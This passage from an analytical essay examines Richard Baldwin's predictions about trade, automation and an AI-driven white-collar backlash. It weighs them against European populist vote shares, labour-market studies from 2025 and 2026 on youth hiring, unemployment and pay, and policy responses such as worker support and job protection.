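Steven Davis, an economist who interviewed Baldwin for the Hoover Institution, disputed the American half of the comparison. He cited official figures indicating that the American safety net had become considerably more redistributive since 1979, and Pew figures that put middle-class income growth since the 1970s at about 60% after inflation. The middle class had shrunk from 61% to 51% of households, but he said about 80% of that decline came from people moving into a higher income group.

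Baldwin replied that spending had risen largely because American medical care was so expensive, and that life expectancy and other outcomes were worse than elsewhere. This answer is weak on its own, because bad health has many causes besides lost jobs. Davis, for example, mentioned research that traces much of the regional variation in opioid addiction to how doctors prescribed. Baldwin's better point was that countries need active labour market policy, which helps workers move into new jobs. A country can spend more on pensions and hospitals every year without providing any such help. He would still need to measure that help across countries and compare it with how people voted.

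### The radical right in generous welfare states

European elections make the claim of a "greatly moderated" backlash hard to accept. Kenworthy reports in *The right-wing populist challenge* that the average vote share of right-wing populist parties across rich democracies rose from 1% in the 1980s to 5% in the 2000s and 14% in the first half of the 2020s. Since 2018 they have reached 20% or more in half of the countries. Some of their best results came in countries with very generous welfare states. In Denmark, which Baldwin had praised for helping its workers through change, the Danish People's Party won 21% in 2015. The Sweden Democrats won just over 20% in 2022, and Austria's Freedom Party came first in 2024 with nearly 29%.

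Viktor Orbán's populist party, Fidesz, lost Hungary's election in April 2026 after four straight wins, but Pew Research Center's *Right-Wing Populism in the Decade Since Brexit* (2026) still describes right-wing populists as a regular feature of European politics.

Baldwin answers that Europeans are angry about immigration, which he told Davis was "a different issue". But if anger about immigration doesn't count as a backlash against lost jobs, then much of the Brexit vote, one of his two original examples, may not count either. If it does count, then the European backlash has been large despite the helping hand. The robot study by Anelli and colleagues gives a reason to count it. They found that exposure to automation raised support for parties that campaign mainly against immigrants, so some people who are angry about lost jobs may be voting against immigration.

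The contrast between trade and immigration may also be too simple. *The Backlash of Globalization*, a review with data on 23 advanced democracies, documents a shift towards protectionism and isolation among voters, legislatures and governments from the mid-1990s.

Electoral systems are another reason the backlash looked bigger in the United States. In most of Europe, a radical-right party with 20% of the vote gets roughly 20% of the seats. American elections leave little room for a third party, but a candidate who wins the nomination of one of the two major parties can take the presidency with the votes of that party's usual supporters. Danieli and colleagues estimate that the United States has a relatively large pool of potential radical-right voters, whom its electoral system would otherwise hide. The difference between Trump's victory and the Sweden Democrats' 20% is therefore a poor measure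 of how angry voters were in each country.

A weaker version of Baldwin's claim could still be true. Good support for workers might reduce the number of votes that a given job loss shifts to the radical right, even while immigration and other causes raise the radical right's total. To test this, researchers would have to compare equally exposed workers in countries with more and less generous support. National vote shares aren't enough because they combine the effects of all the causes.

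### A conditional pattern

Baldwin said in 2019 that a country's treatment of displaced workers affects how they react, and in 2025 he made this his main explanation of the backlash. In his later account, technology and trade can still cause an upheaval everywhere, but whether a backlash follows, and how strong it is, depends on what governments do. A forecast for AI would then have to differ from country to country, and a country that avoided a backlash would be evidence for this explanation only if it had helped its workers.

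The target of the backlash depends on politics too. Baldwin told Davis that middle-class Americans now believed globalisation had harmed them, "rather than automation or any other big trend". He thinks politicians of both parties encouraged this belief because foreigners were easier to blame than their own failure to act. By his figures, only about 8% of Americans work in manufacturing and 2% in farming, so tariffs on goods can protect few jobs but raise prices for everyone.

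Resolution, the last stage, also becomes less certain. *New eBook*, Baldwin's summary of his 2025 book *The Great Trade Hack*, describes American protectionism as a loop. Middle-class distress creates pressure to act, but the policies that would help need higher taxes, which voters won't accept. Politicians turn to tariffs and blame foreigners, the tariffs bring no relief, and the distress continues. Baldwin expects this to last for the foreseeable future. In 2019 he had presented backlash as the stage before resolution, but in this loop it helps prevent resolution.

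## The predicted white-collar backlash and the record since 2019

Baldwin expected office workers to join a backlash that factory workers had already begun. He told Knowledge at Wharton that professionals who lost work to software and telemigrants might "join hands" with people hurt by Chinese competition and factory robots. The result could resemble France's yellow vest protests, "but just much larger and much faster". Those protests started over a fuel tax in 2018 and grew into a wider revolt over living costs. Baldwin expected governments to respond with shelterism, his term for rules that shield some service jobs for a time. In the long run, people would settle into more human and local work.

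WorkingNation's *Think about that. Then think about it again* quotes the book's prediction that white-collar robots will displace between one in ten and six in ten jobs "over the next few years". Baldwin adds that if tens or hundreds of millions of people have to change jobs, upheaval will follow "in any version of the future". This is hard to reconcile with his remark on the radio that he was "not predicting" a huge upheaval, since losing even one job in ten within a few years would be a huge shock. He also said there that the experts he had surveyed were guessing about the speed and that he had nothing to add to their estimates.

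In getAbstract's *Almost everyone’s job will be changed by this*, Baldwin suggested that the impact might begin "as a cessation of new hires rather than firings". A New Zealand immigration officer had told him that no officers had lost their jobs to passport machines, because visitor numbers were rising, but that no new officers were in training. In slides for a 2021 talk in Athens, he wrote that the change "won't look like a factory closure".

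In 2019, unemployment was extremely low in many rich countries, although digital technology had been spreading for years. That was a good reason to doubt that an upheaval had started. It was weaker evidence against a future in which firms stop hiring and people take worse jobs, because neither necessarily raises the unemployment rate. In the LSE review, Durongkaveroj complained that Baldwin paid too little attention to job quality.

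### Fewer first jobs, little unemployment

American payroll records now show a pattern close to the one the immigration officer described. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used data on millions of workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread job loss. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been had it kept pace with employment of their less exposed peers. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Firms were mainly hiring fewer young people, not dismissing more of them, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where AI mostly substitutes for human tasks.

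The 19% gap compares employment in more exposed occupations with employment in less exposed ones, so it isn't the share of jobs that disappeared. If employment in the less exposed occupations had grown from 100 to 110, for example, the exposed ones would stand at about 89, an actual fall of 11%. The gap shrinks after controlling for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore present it as an early indicator and don't claim that AI caused it. The gap persists when they exclude technology firms or account for rising interest rates, two common alternative explanations.

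In *Generative AI*, published by the Banque de France in October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found a similar pattern in France. Since the end of 2022, permanent hires of young people have fallen more in the occupations most exposed to AI. Fewer contracts are also ending, which leaves fewer vacancies to fill and could explain some of the drop in hiring. Total employment at firms that use AI intensively doesn't differ significantly from that at other firms.

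Researchers at the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US used a cruder method and got a larger number. They estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if growth had continued at its 2005 to 2019 pace, as Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs*. They also attribute the gap to people whom firms never hired, but caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it. Even if AI caused the whole shortfall, it would be about 4.5% of the expected white-collar jobs, while Baldwin's lowest figure was 10% of all jobs.

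Researchers have found little evidence that AI has raised unemployment. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, studied the summer of 2026, when a new class of American graduates was looking for work. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 didn't jump compared with earlier summers, and it didn't rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when they included people who wanted a job but weren't actively searching. The Yale Budget Lab also found no clear effect on employment in October, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

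Forecasts differ even within one AI company, Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* that in July 2026 Peter McCrory, the company's head of economics, found no relative rise in unemployment among workers whose tasks people often automate with its AI, Claude. McCrory didn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. Amodei's forecast runs until 2030, so he could still be right.

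The number of junior office jobs can fall while unemployment stays steady, because a graduate who fails to find work as an analyst may take a job in a shop and be counted as employed in official statistics. Baldwin predicted this kind of step down when he talked about paralegals becoming Uber drivers. Confirming that it is happening would require following the same people from graduation into their later jobs.

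The evidence on pay is more confusing. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026), of the investment firm Apollo, estimated a 6.7% decline in real wage growth after 2023 in the occupations where people use AI most, with no detectable effect on employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead found that firms were adjusting employment but not base pay. Edlich and Slok also found the largest losses among service workers and the lowest earners, and no significant effect on top earners. This is a strange result for a technology that mainly does office work, and a reason to wait for more evidence.

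Company announcements look more dramatic. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, counted 75,321 job cuts announced by American employers in November 2026, 71% more than in October. Companies, including insurers and makers of consumer products, blamed AI for 28% of them, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) reports that cuts blamed on AI from January to November rose by 160% from the year before, to 142,393. But total announced cuts fell by 41%, and unemployment was only 4.1% in October. Employers' stated reasons are also weak evidence, because automation sounds better to investors than falling sales.

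Telemigration is harder to find in the data. Baldwin told Knowledge at Wharton that the easiest way to see which jobs would go first was to look around the office for people who telecommute. Fairlie and Wu found some link between graduate unemployment in 2026 and how easily people can do an occupation remotely. This could mean firms are sending the work abroad, but software can also often do the jobs that people can do from home. Only records of where the work went could distinguish between these explanations.

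Baldwin's argument about speed nevertheless has prominent supporters. In July 2026 more than 200 economists and researchers, including 15 Nobel laureates, signed a statement called "We Must Act Now". Anton Korinek, one of its organisers, said that steam, electricity and computers each gave societies decades to adapt, while AI "may give us only a few years", according to Human Resources Director's *More than 200 economists call for urgent AI workforce policies* (2026). The statement supports the concern about speed, but it does not test Baldwin's forecast because it includes no specific occupations or dates.

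### Public fear and political action

Far more Americans fear AI job losses than say they have lost a job to AI. In August 2025, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 71% of Americans feared AI would cause permanent job losses, according to the news summary site Briefly. A year later, the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned a survey of 1,250 American workers, and about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. Three times as many credited AI with a promotion or other advancement, as SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) reports.

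The figures aren't directly comparable. Dixon's question could not identify people whom AI kept from getting a first job, and they would rarely know that AI was the reason. The Reuters/Ipsos poll was about the country's future, not the respondent's own position. Built In's *The Job Market Might Be a Mess, But Don’t Blame AI* describes the worry as AI putting "too many people out of work permanently".

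Fear on this scale could contribute to a backlash, but a poll about worry doesn't measure whether anyone will vote differently. Danieli and colleagues found that the radical right in Europe grew largely because voters gave more weight to views they already held. Most Americans could therefore worry about AI and jobs for years while voting on prices or immigration, then change their votes quickly if AI and jobs became a priority.

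Opposition to AI also has causes unrelated to Baldwin's mechanism. Parents may want to keep chatbots away from children, residents may object to a data centre's demand for electricity, and others may fear that AI will become dangerous. Any of these groups could win laws that slow the technology even if no office worker had lost a job. To test Baldwin's forecast, researchers would have to ask protesters and voters what they are angry about, and check whether people in occupations exposed to AI are more likely to cite jobs.

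Baldwin told Nelson that displaced workers might never work out whom to blame, because the losses would be scattered across so many tasks and firms. But he also predicted that left-leaning Democrats would redirect existing anger from China and immigrants towards technology, and that "Big tech will become the scapegoat." By his own account in 2025, middle-class Americans still blamed globalisation. That is a problem for the alliance he feared, because a former factory worker who wants tariffs and a young graduate who wants limits on AI don't yet have the same demand, even though both have lost out to economic change.

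A fall in hiring may also be a poor basis for a revolt. The farm workers in the Swing riots lost the same winter work at about the same time and lived in the same villages. Graduates who are never hired have no colleagues or union to organise with. Many would complain online instead, a form of dissent that Durongkaveroj noted the book omits. Baldwin's forecast becomes more plausible if firms begin dismissing experienced staff in large groups, since those people know each other and know what they have lost.

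### Protecting workers or protecting jobs

In the Athens slides, Baldwin gave governments three options, in order of how far they interfere with technology:

- **Plan A** is to help workers adjust: "Protect workers, not jobs." He wrote that this needs nothing new, only more of the same and faster.
- **Plan B** is shelterism. His examples are the restrictions on Uber, the nineteenth-century red-flag laws that made someone walk ahead of a motor vehicle, and featherbedding, which forces employers to keep more workers than they need.
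- **Plan D**, his "nuclear option", is to use employment protection law to slow the adoption of AI and remote foreign work. He warned of "severe unintended consequences" but thought it could slow the upheaval.

Plan A resembles the Danish system he had praised to The World. It helps people who have lost a job more than graduates who have never had one, because unemployment insurance and retraining usually begin after a dismissal. If AI mainly reduces hiring, Plan A would need a new part after all, such as paid training places or subsidies for first jobs.

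Shelterism has the opposite weakness, because rules that make it harder to replace staff protect existing employees and can make employers more reluctant to hire. Present evidence suggests that these employees are not the ones in trouble. The case for such rules is that they give industries more time to adapt, which matters if jobs disappear faster than new ones replace them for only a few years. HR Reporter's *The hollowing out of white-collar work* describes Baldwin's idea as using existing regulations to provide that time.

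In May 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the first executive order by an American governor on job losses from AI, according to Post Labor Investing, which cites The New York Times. The order directs state agencies to expand training for white-collar workers whose roles are likely to disappear. They must also study subsidies for companies that keep their staff, and universal basic capital, which would give every resident a stake in shares, bonds or wealth funds. The training belongs to Plan A and the retention subsidies are a mild form of shelter, but the order doesn't stop companies from replacing workers.

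Some workers and politicians have sought harder limits. Hollywood writers won restrictions on studios' use of AI in their 2023 contract, after a strike of almost five months. In 2024 Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required a human safety operator in heavy driverless trucks. In 2025 Senator Bernie Moreno introduced the HIRE Act, which would put a 25% tax on American companies' payments for outsourced services. The writers' contract is the closest of these to what Baldwin had in mind, but it depended on a union that could stop production, and most American office workers have no union.

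### Baldwin's changed view of AI

Baldwin became less worried about AI taking jobs. Baldwin (2024), in *Unexpected consequences of GenAI for globalisation*, argued that generative AI "doesn't automate work" and "does not work on its own". He compared it to Microsoft Office, which every firm uses without gaining an edge over the others. Office workers leave many tasks undone and compromise on others to meet deadlines, so he expected them to use the time they saved to do more and better work. He predicted "little jobs displacement" and thought middle-class incomes would rise most because AI helps the least skilled workers most. In 2020 he and Forslid had expected globotics to widen inequality within rich countries.

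He also presented an experiment in which he and two colleagues hired 100 American and 100 South African online professionals and had half of each group use AI to draft an email, create an advertising concept and analyse sales figures. The Americans scored higher on every task, but AI raised both groups' scores and narrowed the gap between them. American professionals then tried to guess which answers came from Americans. They were right 60% of the time when the workers had not used AI, and their guesses were close to random when they had. Random guesses would be right about half the time, so the difference that AI removed was already small.

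The experiment is hard to reconcile with the promise of little displacement. If AI makes a South African's work almost as good as an American's but the South African still earns far less, an employer has more reason to move the job, even though a human still does it. Baldwin said as much when he told his audience to expect "a global tidal wave of talent". He had come to attribute much of the threat to telemigrants rather than white-collar robots, but American office workers could lose out in either case.

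In 2026 Baldwin still didn't expect lasting job losses across the whole economy. In a talk summarised by the business forum IMA India, he argued that AI would mainly destroy job descriptions, though some sectors could suffer severely. He reasoned that automation reduces the number of workers needed for each unit of output but also makes the output cheaper, so people may buy enough more of it to keep employment up. He also warned, as he hadn't in the 2024 slides, that businesses could mistake a quiet early phase for safety and then face a "Holy Cow" moment as AI systems begin to improve agents and workflows. On that view, the weak employment effects of 2026 are poor evidence of what will happen in 2028.

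AI agents now carry out a series of steps towards a goal with little supervision, so the claim that generative AI does not work on its own is out of date. IMD, Baldwin's school, calls 2026 the year when agentic AI "begins displacing jobs, rather than merely augmenting them". But McCrory found no job in the US government's classification for which Claude handled every task, and according to Lichtenberg, complex work still needed people to direct it and catch mistakes. Even so, a firm can need fewer people for a job without automating every task in it, as Baldwin pointed out in 2019 with the example of tractors and farmers.

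The same progress weakens Baldwin's account of the resolution stage. In 2019 he told The World and Knowledge at Wharton that AI was bad at managing and motivating people, creativity, ethics and unknown situations, and that the jobs of the future would consist of such tasks. He reasoned that machine learning needed a large data set, a clear question and a clear outcome. Generative AI can work from a vague request, and in his own experiment it improved the advertising concepts. It has also reached professional analysis. EconoTimes reports that Jason Furman, a former chairman of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, estimated that about ten people with AI could do much of the council's analytical work.

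The prediction that work would become more local has held up better than the prediction that it would become more human. Telemigrants and software agents still can't be physically present. Baldwin gave getAbstract the example of the London Underground, where ticket staff moved to the platforms to help passengers after machines took over selling and checking tickets. Care, construction and restaurant work are protected for similar reasons, at least until robots improve. But an accountant who becomes a care worker may earn much less, and Baldwin doesn't explain what would raise her pay.

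Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, proposes to provide such jobs by using revenue from AI's productivity gains to create work in caregiving, education and public services. He argues that full employment would let workers demand better pay, as Irwin and Brown report. His plan would turn more human and more local work into a political settlement, which is what resolution meant in Baldwin's history. But it would need public money, and Baldwin attributed the American backlash in 2025 to voters' refusal to pay the taxes that would help displaced workers.
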